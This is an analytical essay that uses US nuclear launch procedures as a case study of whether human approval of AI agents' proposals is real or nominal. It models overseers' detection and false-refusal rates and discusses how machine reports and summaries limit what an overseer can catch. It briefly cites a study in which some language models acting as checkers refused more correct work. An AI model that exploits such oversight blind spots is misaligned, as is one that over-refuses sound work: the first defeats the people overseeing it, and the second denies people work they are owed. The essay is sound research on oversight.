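# Nuclear launch authority as a case study of nominal human oversight of advanced AI

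## Who can order a nuclear launch, and how long is there to decide?

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone holds it and needs nobody's agreement. The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948 and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). But the president would depend on satellites, radars, computers and several layers of staff to detect an attack, judge how likely it was to be real and lay out the possible replies. The president would then choose, perhaps within minutes. Several governments have promised to keep a human in charge of that choice as artificial intelligence spreads through their armed forces. Proposals for governing advanced AI often rest on a similar promise, that a person will approve important actions before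 the software takes them. The nuclear procedure is old and fairly well documented, so it offers a way to examine how much such a promise achieves in practice.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people that inform the president's launch decision and carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists its five official functions: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting war plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. Much of this work happens before the president makes a decision.

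### From detection to launch

Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructed the American launch process from public documents and interviews with former officials. One of them was Robert Kehler, a retired general who once ran US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. The system exists mainly for cases in which the military has to wake the president.

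Infrared satellites detect the heat from a large missile's engines almost as soon as it launches. Ground stations process the data and send it to STRATCOM in Omaha, to the joint US–Canadian aerospace warning command (NORAD) in Colorado, and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Warning teams at STRATCOM and NORAD then give their commanders a first assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can confirm the track of an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from.

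US practice calls for agreement between sensors that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. It is less clear how firmly that rule would hold in a crisis. Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle says a president might order a launch before the radars have reported. The difference matters because waiting for radar can take up a third of a missile's thirty-minute flight.

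Meanwhile, duty officers on a conference call try to confirm what they are seeing and bring in more senior people until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip most of these steps. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would add their views if the president wanted them. Any of these people might be out of reach, and the president may ignore them all. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", run by an officer at the Pentagon command centre.

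The options are in a book inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always keeps close to the president. Planners wrote the options in advance to meet objectives set by the White House, and lawyers reviewed them. After President Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a fast decision, planners cut it down to something a later aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can choose a prepared option, wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new one. STRATCOM could prepare a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives.

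To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code only proves the president's identity. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Officers there could send it within one minute. Launch crews check the message against codes from their own safes. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines would be ready in about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile once it has launched.

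### Who may refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. A nuclear strike order is judged under the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be necessary, distinguish military from civilian targets, and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military aim. An officer has no right to refuse an order merely because they think it unwise. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate brief on launch authority, expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler similarly says that an officer who takes an unexplained call from the president should ask what is going on and say that the command centre needs more information.

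According to Knight-Boyle, the only people in a position to object in practice are the senior officers at the command centre and, probably, the STRATCOM commander. Crews in the missile fields can check whether the order is authentic, but they have almost no information about why it was given, so they presume that it is lawful. A crew also cannot stop a launch by refusing alone. Five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty missiles, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse.

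Officials have twice tried to improvise a further check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if a launch order came. Neither instruction was binding. Milley told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

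A war would weaken the legal check further, because more strikes would be defensible. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, says a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners showed that it would save 170 million Americans. The legal check also doesn't directly address false alarms. If everyone on the call believes that missiles are on their way, an order to retaliate may look lawful, and the officers entitled to question it are relying on much the same sensor data as the president.

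### Minutes, hours or days

The president has the least time to decide under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. The argument for it is that an enemy could destroy land-based missiles in their fixed silos, and the command network might not survive either. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in about half that time. Detection, assessment, briefing, decision and launch all have to happen before then, which some analysts estimate leaves the president less than ten minutes.

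If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, radar confirms the attack at minute ten, transmitting the order takes one minute and firing the silo missiles takes two, about seventeen minutes remain to assess the data, find the president, connect the advisers, explain the situation, choose an option and authenticate the order. A 15-minute flight leaves far less time. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

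The president does not have to meet this deadline. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president could wait to see whether the missiles land before replying. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. Analysts disagree about how much the option to wait reduces the pressure to launch. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina argue that keeping silo missiles on high alert pushes a president towards launching, because missiles that are not used may be destroyed. Others, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, answer that no president would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Weaver adds that the pressure depends on the state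 of the forces. On an ordinary day the bombers are not on alert and fewer submarines are at sea, so losing the silos would be a serious loss. It would matter less in a crisis, when more bombers and submarines are ready. If he is right, the pressure to meet the deadline is greatest in a surprise attack outside a crisis, which is perhaps also when a warning is easiest to doubt.

Other routes to a launch order are much slower. Shanahan (2025), a retired general with long experience of military AI, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in some scenarios. Kehler's examples of such scenarios are a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary, a regional war against one, and a regional war that has grown beyond what anyone expected. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president who raised first use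 in one of these situations would start a conversation with no incoming missiles to set a deadline. Such decisions may be becoming more important. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to revise its nuclear guidance to place more emphasis on limited strikes. The ten-minute figure is therefore the worst case and should not be treated as the length of every nuclear decision.

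The times above also apply only to the United States. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as similar in kind, a vast Cold War network under a single decision-maker, and China's as much simpler and free of old hardware. India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies chaired by their prime ministers. Russia also has Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system inherited from the Soviet Union and associated with an attack that kills the leadership. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official and so an outsider to the Russian system, says he thinks Moscow wanted Perimeter because it did not trust its own people to carry out the order. Far less is public about who would speak to whom in Moscow or Beijing, and for how long, than about the American process.

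### What governments have promised

A system with a "human in the loop" may not take a given action until a person approves it. (With a human *on* the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it.) The nuclear pledges use the idea of a human in the loop in different ways. The table follows the texts that the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collected in July 2026.

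| Date | Who | What humans are to control | Does it cover informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, UK and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| October 2022 | US, Nuclear Posture Review | The same, with a human "in the loop" | Yes |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
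| December 2024 | Russia, comment to the UN | The operation of weapons systems that use AI | No |
| December 2024 | US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No |
| May 2026 | US, report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |

McGuire says he proposed a pledge of this kind at the White House in 2021, that Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want AI to make such decisions, and that the line got into the 2022 American review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. He also rejects the popular reading that the pledge keeps AI out of NC3. He thinks AI belongs throughout early warning and that the pledge restricts only the decision to use the weapons. But the text requires a human "in the loop" for everything critical to informing the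 president, which extends to the warning system.

The U.S. Congress took the opposite approach in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which calls for human action in carrying out the president's decisions but does not address how the president is informed. The same section welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official who appears alongside McGuire, finds the clause more demanding about what happens after the president decides, since it seems to require that commanders below the president also act in person.

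The international texts are weaker. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden administration, would not call the Biden–Xi statement an agreement; the two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the term. In its report to the 2026 review conference, Russia claimed that human judgement has a "decisive role" in nuclear matters but gave no way to verify this.

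The US report of May 2026 kept the word "informing" but dropped "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation, and the cut may be only editorial. But the older wording requires a person at every critical step, while a single officer at the end of an automated chain might satisfy the newer one.

Under a strict reading of the promise about informing, people would have to judge for themselves whether a heat source was a missile, whether the radar tracks matched it, whether the stated level of confidence was justified and whether the summary for the president left out anything important. A looser reading would be satisfied if somebody heard the computer's result and passed it on. The pledges do not specify which actions are critical, what the human must be able to see, how much time that person needs or whether he or she could stop the report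 from going up the chain of command. The Pentagon's 2012 definition is little help because it concerns operators who select and authorise specific targets, not people who classify plumes of heat. Shanahan also points to a gap outside NC3, where AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape a president's view of a crisis without the president knowing.

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Flatoff, Liang and Clarke (2026) report in *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* that the NPT conference had ended without consensus. In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way summit, after the last treaty limits on the two largest arsenals had expired (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2026).

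### AI agents and sign-off

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction between steps. Sign-off is a person's approval of an AI system's proposed action or plan before the system carries it out. For example, a programmer might let an agent repair a database on condition that it asks before deleting anything. By the time it asks, the agent has already decided what the problem is, which remedy to propose and how to describe it.

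The programmer may answer dozens of small requests in a day, while the president may never face a launch decision. But each has the right to refuse, and each depends on others for the facts that would justify refusing. If a president with trained advisers and two kinds of sensor would still have little chance of spotting a false warning in ten minutes, then clicking to approve an agent's plan may protect people less than it appears to. If the advisers and the second sensor do catch errors, similar supports might make human approval of AI agents' plans worthwhile.

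## When is human oversight only nominal?

Human oversight is nominal when a person has the right to refuse a proposal but is about as likely to refuse a sound proposal as a wrong one. This is true whatever the person's rank and however formal the procedure. A proposal is wrong if it ought not to go ahead, given the facts and the purposes the overseer is there to serve. Examples include a launch order based on a false alarm and an agent's plan to delete a database that people still use.

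Three numbers describe the situation: the share of proposals that are wrong (*p*), the share of wrong proposals that the overseer refuses (the detection rate, *d*), and the share of sound proposals that the overseer refuses (the false-refusal rate, *f*). Wrong proposals that get through make up *p*(1 − *d*) of all proposals. The difference *d* − *f* measures how closely refusals track error. If it is 1, the overseer refuses every wrong proposal and no sound ones. If it is 0, the overseer is as likely to approve a wrong proposal as a sound one, which is no better than refusing proposals at random at the same rate.

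This approach comes from signal detection theory, which studies how observers distinguish signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems.

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 proposals and 10 of them are wrong, so *p* is 0.01. An attentive overseer refuses 8 of the 10 wrong proposals and 22 of the 990 sound ones, so *d* is 0.8, *f* is about 0.02, and two wrong proposals get through. An inattentive overseer refuses 1 wrong proposal and 29 sound ones, perhaps because those proposals looked unfamiliar. In this case *d* is 0.1, *f* is about 0.03, and nine wrong proposals get through. The difference *d* − *f* is 0.78 for the attentive overseer and 0.07 for the inattentive one. Oversight has no natural cut-off below which it becomes nominal, but a difference of 0.07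 is surely close to nominal.

### What each kind of error costs

Someone who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of 0, and all ten wrong proposals go ahead. Someone who refuses everything has a *d* and an *f* of 1, and no wrong proposals go ahead. Both people have a *d* − *f* of 0, despite these very different consequences. The equal score is fair in one respect, because their answers give no information about which proposals were wrong.

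A president who had privately resolved never to launch on warning would be like the person who refuses everything. Whatever the warning centres reported, this president would wait to see whether the missiles landed. The president would not be checking the accuracy of the warning, since a true alarm and a false one would get the same answer. The resolve would prevent every launch on a false alarm, but in a real attack the country might lose its silo-based missiles and perhaps much of its command network. Some people would say that launching before impact is never right, even when the attack is real. On that view, the president would be a perfect overseer, because every proposal to launch before impact should be refused.

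This president has made the decision in advance, with time to think, and nothing that happens on the night can change it. The case-by-case review is therefore nominal, but human control over the policy is about as real as it could be, so it would be odd to call the president a rubber stamp.

To compare such cases, we also have to consider how much harm each kind of error does. If approving a wrong proposal does harm *A* and refusing a sound one does harm *R*, the average harm per proposal is *p*(1 − *d*)*A* + (1 − *p*)*fR*. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 invented proposals, with *R* set at 1 and three values for *A*.

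| Overseer | Wrong proposals approved | Sound proposals refused | *d* − *f* | Total cost, *A* = 10 | Total cost, *A* = 100 | Total cost, *A* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2 | 22 | 0.78 | 42 | 222 | 2,022 |
| Inattentive | 9 | 29 | 0.07 | 119 | 929 | 9,029 |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 990 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

If a wrong approval is only ten times as bad as a false refusal, the inattentive overseer does worse than automatic approval, because they catch one bad proposal but refuse 29 sound ones. If it is a thousand times as bad, refusing everything does better than even the attentive overseer, who still approves two disastrous proposals. Refusing everything becomes the better policy once the ratio exceeds 484. An overseer who is good at telling sound proposals from bad ones can therefore still be the wrong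 safeguard if the action is terrible enough.

The table also treats all wrong proposals as equally harmful, but some will be worse than others. An overseer who catches eight misnamed files and misses two deleted databases has a detection rate of 0.8 but has protected very little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, avoid this problem by judging oversight on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By their standard, the president who never launches on warning might be a very effective overseer. Their standard is probably the better final test, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to estimate the harm from events that did not happen. Detection and false-refusal rates are easier to measure, at least where proposals are frequent enough.

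### What a high approval rate proves

Both overseers in the example approved 970 of 1,000 proposals, so someone who saw only the 97% approval rate could not tell them apart. A perfect overseer would have approved 990 and would therefore have looked more like a rubber stamp than either. When errors are rare, an ideal overseer approves nearly everything, and any large number of refusals must be mostly mistakes.

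Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction for people who receive advice from an AI system. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own judgement differs from it. A person can lose out by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, or by following it as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues measure these two losses separately and in terms of payoffs, so a mistaken choice between two nearly equal options counts for little.

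*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found that guidance from European and British data protection authorities treated very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision was really automated. Such agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion but a poor test. If 1% of proposals are wrong and an overseer has to refuse 10% to look independent, the overseer must refuse at least 90 sound proposals in every thousand.

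Refusals don't necessarily improve decisions either. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detention rates rose as a result. Higher detention rates alone don't show that the judges were wrong about particular defendants, but Green also cites experiments in which people mostly departed from algorithmic advice when they should have followed it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the totals, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

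The approval rate is more useful when the machine's error rate is known. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a study of AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. This seems right, given enough cases. If 1% of the machine's proposals are wrong, an overseer who catches 80% of errors and never refuses a sound proposal still has a 45% chance of approving 100 proposals in a row, so a run of that length proves very little. The chance of approving 500 in a row is about 2%, which makes such a run hard to reconcile with careful review.

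A more direct method is to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches, but people may be better at catching planted errors than the machine's own. Ghanem borrows a formula from software reliability research. The probability that an error occurs and escapes review is the machine's average error rate multiplied by the reviewer's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two. The covariance is positive when the situations that mislead the machine also tend to mislead the reviewer. If our attentive overseer missed 20% of planted errors but 60% of the agent's own, six wrong proposals would get through instead of two. So the *d* in *p*(1 − *d*) must be the detection rate for the machine's own errors.

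The false-refusal rate needs measuring too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements in which language models checked compliance work, some of it accompanied by elaborate accounts of how it was done. It found that these accounts did not make the models miss more errors, but did lead some models to refuse more correct work. Those models had become more likely to refuse without any change in their ability to tell good work from bad, a shift that a single accuracy score would hide. The result doesn't show how people would react, but the same measurement problem arises with human overseers, because they can raise their detection rate by becoming more suspicious of everything.

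### An overseer who sees only the machine's report

Attention can only do so much for an overseer whose information is poor. A result in information theory called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. It holds that processing a signal cannot increase the information that the signal carries about its source. If the state of the world, *W*, affects the overseer's decision, *D*, only through the machine's report, *M*, then

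*I*(*W*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, an overseer whose only evidence is the report cannot know more about the world than the report contains.

A warning display might read "attack, high confidence" both when missiles are coming and when a certain computer fault occurs. A president who sees only the display can treat the two situations differently only by chance. For those cases *d* equals *f*, however wise or calm the president is, and adding a second person who reads the same display doesn't change that. The limit can also be partial. If nine in ten of an agent's wrong proposals come with reports that nobody could distinguish from reports on sound ones, *d* − *f* cannot exceed 0.1.

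The overseer does not have to accept the report's conclusion. An agent's log may show that a backup failed even though the summary at the top describes the job as safe, and a careful reader could notice. But the summary cannot add information to the log. Guo and colleagues argue similarly that a perfectly rational person who already has the details of a case and the AI's recommendation would gain nothing from an explanation derived from them. In practice, a clear summary may help someone who would never have finished reading the log, but a reader who stops at the summary will miss whatever it left out.

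A person who sees only the report can still contribute, for example, prior knowledge of how likely an attack is. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the daily chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The president sees the same display in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the president believed beforehand.

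Knowing in advance that 1% of an agent's proposals are wrong helps an overseer decide how suspicious to be in general, but not which proposals to refuse. Knowing that the payroll department needs this particular database tonight does help with that choice, because it is evidence about the case at hand that did not come through the report. With such evidence, the inequality no longer sets the limit. The evidence is most valuable when it is independent, meaning that it does not share the report's sources of error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

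The overseer also contributes value judgments. Even an accurate report of incoming missiles would not settle whether killing millions of people in reply is justified. Somebody also has to decide how sure one must be before acting. That decision depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from failing to act on a real one, and a person can make it sensibly with no more information about the case than the machine has.

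### What an overseer needs

Detection rates describe how well oversight works, but not why it fails. For that it helps to look at what the overseer needs in order to do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can actually change what happens.
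- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how much of each the overseer needs depends on the task. They also argue that someone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. An overseer who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if the paperwork implies otherwise.

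Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A missile crew's power to refuse is close to a pseudo-option when two other crews in the squadron are enough to launch. The president does have the power to prevent a launch by refusing to order it, so any weakness in the president's oversight most plausibly lies in limited knowledge and time.

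Sterz and colleagues do not list competence or time as separate conditions, because both affect whether the other conditions are met. An expert is more likely to recognise a bad diagnosis, and a few seconds may be too short for anyone to find out what is going on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve the outputs of AI targeting systems, mainly checking a demographic characteristic and not examining how the system had classified the target. Twenty seconds might be enough for that check, but it is too short to find an error in the classification.

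Self-control can fail because a task is boring. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the job is badly designed, and telling people to concentrate probably won't fix it.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes two cases in which staff met some conditions for effective oversight but not others. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported income, staff were supposed to review debt notices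 before they went out. The EDPS considers that they had the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. It is hard to stay willing to refuse when refusing counts against you, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a design principle that overriding a system should not harm a person's career.

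*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained and competent staff with enough authority. An organisation could meet all these requirements in good faith and still not know what share of wrong outputs its staff refuse to follow.

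Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, of which seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined the term precisely, but they referred to three conditions: the freedom to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green found problems with each. People with the freedom to disagree often use it badly. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The conditions may all be necessary, but a person can appear to meet them and still have a low detection rate. Green also identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that organisations tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

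## What do machines settle before the president is asked?

By the time a president hears that missiles may be on their way, other people and machines have already shaped the question. Upstream framing is the selection, classification and summarising that determines what a question looks like before it reaches the decider. For a missile warning, it includes deciding how strong a signal must be to count, what sort of object produced it, which reports belong together, how confident the warning sounds, what it leaves out and which responses the president sees. Engineers made some of these choices years ago in software that applies them in seconds, and officers make others during the alert.

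### From a heat source to a briefing

Infrared satellites can pick up fires and reflected sunlight as well as rocket engines, so engineers have to set a detection threshold, which is how bright and long-lasting a source must be before the system reports it. A lower threshold misses fewer missiles but raises more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless sources give an average reading of 0 and missiles an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would reduce the share of missiles missed from about 16% to about 2%, but the system would report one in 44 harmless sources instead of one in 740.

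The best threshold for reporting a signal depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *P* be the probability that a signal comes from a missile, *M* the harm from missing a missile and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Reporting the signal does less expected harm than ignoring it when *PM* > (1 − *P*)*F*, or *P* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore report anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. That may be sensible, because the first report only alerts officers who can look further. But it builds a value judgement into a technical setting, and the president may never learn what that judgement was. The United States does not publish the thresholds it uses.

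Software then classifies the source. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use fixed rules to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, then send the result to people for validation. The same input always gives the same output, and nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect. But operators who see a labelled missile track are checking a conclusion the software has already reached, and they may never see a heat source that it classifies as harmless.

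The next choice is which reports to combine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 specialists, confirms that the United States already uses rule-based AI to fuse data from several command centres for early warning. NORAD's Pathfinder system also merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner report that the data used to be in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together.

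Software that merges sensor data must determine whether two radar returns come from one object or two, and what to display when sensor readings conflict. The merged picture is easier to read, but it may not show whether three sensors detected an object or only one. This matters for the American practice of waiting until two different kinds of sensor agree. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million occasions. If they share some software, and the second sensor is wrong on 1% of the occasions when the first is, both will be wrong together once in 100,000 occasions, but the display would look the same.

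Officers at STRATCOM and NORAD still state how confident they are that an attack is under way. Planned systems would attach a machine's score to each alert, and that score would be easy to misread. A score of 0.9 might mean that nine in ten objects with this heat signature turned out to be missiles. That would not make an attack 90% likely, since the missile could be on a test flight. Agahi (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

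People also decide what to leave out of the briefing, and human planners wrote the strike options in the president's book. The table shows which tasks are done by people and which by machines, as far as public accounts describe them.

| Choice | Who or what makes it today | What officials or researchers plan or propose |
|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold | Engineers set it and software applies it | Software that spots readings from faulty sensors |
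| Classification | Fixed rules identify a launch and trajectory; people validate the result | Machine learning that filters out false tracks; sensors that tell decoys from missiles |
| Fusion of sources | Software merges data from many sensors and command centres | Software that also merges video and intelligence reports, within seconds |
| Stated confidence | Officers give an assessment | Alerts with a machine-made confidence score |
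| What to leave out | Displays filter the data; officers and advisers choose what to pass on | Decision aids that condense large volumes of data |
| Responses shown | Planners write options in advance and can adapt them | AI help in preparing new options within minutes |

The table may make the system sound more modern than it is. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes operations centres where staff still enter information by hand or read it out over secure phones, and some nuclear command systems used floppy disks until 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop concluded that much of the American system is too old to run current AI, and could not establish whether anyone was considering generative AI for it.

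The workshop's participants rated early warning as a low-stakes use of AI, and planning, targeting and decision support as riskier. That ranking makes sense if early warning uses fixed rules that people have tested for decades, but the stages are less separate than it implies. A decision aid can only compare responses to the situation the warning system reports, so if that report is wrong, even a faultless comparison will mislead the president.

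### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

In their model, the boss finds out the merits of the available projects with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Finding out takes effort, so *E* is usually less than 1. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends *his* favourite, and she approves it because she has nothing better to go on. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and in those cases he has the real authority. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on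 average, where α measures how closely their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.9 and α is 0.8, the subordinate in effect decides 81% of the time and the boss can expect about 0.75*B*. If she refused everything she had not investigated, she could expect only 0.1*B*. So rubber-stamping can be rational, and this boss would be worse off if she acted more independently without also learning more.

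Overload makes rubber-stamping more common because a boss with many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal. Urgency has a similar effect. In one version of the model, the boss can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and any delay reduces the benefit. She checks less when the opportunity expires sooner, and if her interests match the subordinate's closely enough, she approves without checking at all.

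A missile warning resembles this model only in part. A company loses sales for every day it delays a product, while a president with a fixed deadline loses little by asking questions until shortly before it, although the deadline limits how much the president can find out. A more serious difference is that approving blindly in the model does better on average than doing nothing. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, so an uninformed president may well do better to refuse. The model explains why a president would rely on the warning centres' account of the facts, but it gives no reason to launch on the strength of that account.

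Warning software also differs from the subordinate in the model because it has no aims of its own. If the president can only accept the software's output, real authority over that part of the decision belongs to the people who set its rules and thresholds. They may be a contractor's engineers and the officers who approved their design, and some may have retired long before the alarm sounds.

Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates work harder at finding good projects when the boss is too busy to interfere. Overruling software presumably does not reduce its effort. A programmer who gets dozens of approval requests a day from AI agents therefore has the drawbacks of overload without the benefit that might justify it in a human organisation.

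### Conclusions without their evidence

Subordinates gain real authority when they send their conclusions up and keep the evidence. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in a 1958 book on organisations. In their example, somebody turns detailed questionnaires into statistical tables, and everyone higher up sees only the tables. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes their argument that the recipient of such a message can hardly judge whether it is correct. March and Simon say the recipient can check that the message is consistent with itself and with other messages, and can allow for the known biases of its source, but must otherwise "repose his confidence in the editing process".

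Organisations have to summarise information as it moves up. A president with ten minutes cannot inspect raw infrared data and would learn nothing from it. But when officers settle their doubts before the briefing and leave them out, the uncertainty remains. If an analyst judged that a faint track was 60% likely to be a missile, and the next officer reported "one missile", the president would not learn the fact most relevant to whether to wait.

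Hansen and Borch studied how machine learning absorbs uncertainty in finance, drawing on 182 interviews in the industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk management. The models reduced uncertainty about markets but added uncertainty about the models themselves, since even specialists often could not explain how a neural network had reached its prediction. Designers of warning systems would face a similar trade-off if they replaced fixed rules with neural networks. The new classifier might be more accurate, but an officer who doubted its output would have no rule to look up. The officer would also probably never see how the classifier performs in a real attack, whereas a trader can see how a model performs over thousands of trades.

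The loss can build up over several steps even if everyone is careful. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each does competent work, but an important assumption drops out along the way, which Hill calls "qualification attrition". If a caveat had a 90% chance of surviving each of four handovers, it would reach the decision-maker only about 66% of the time.

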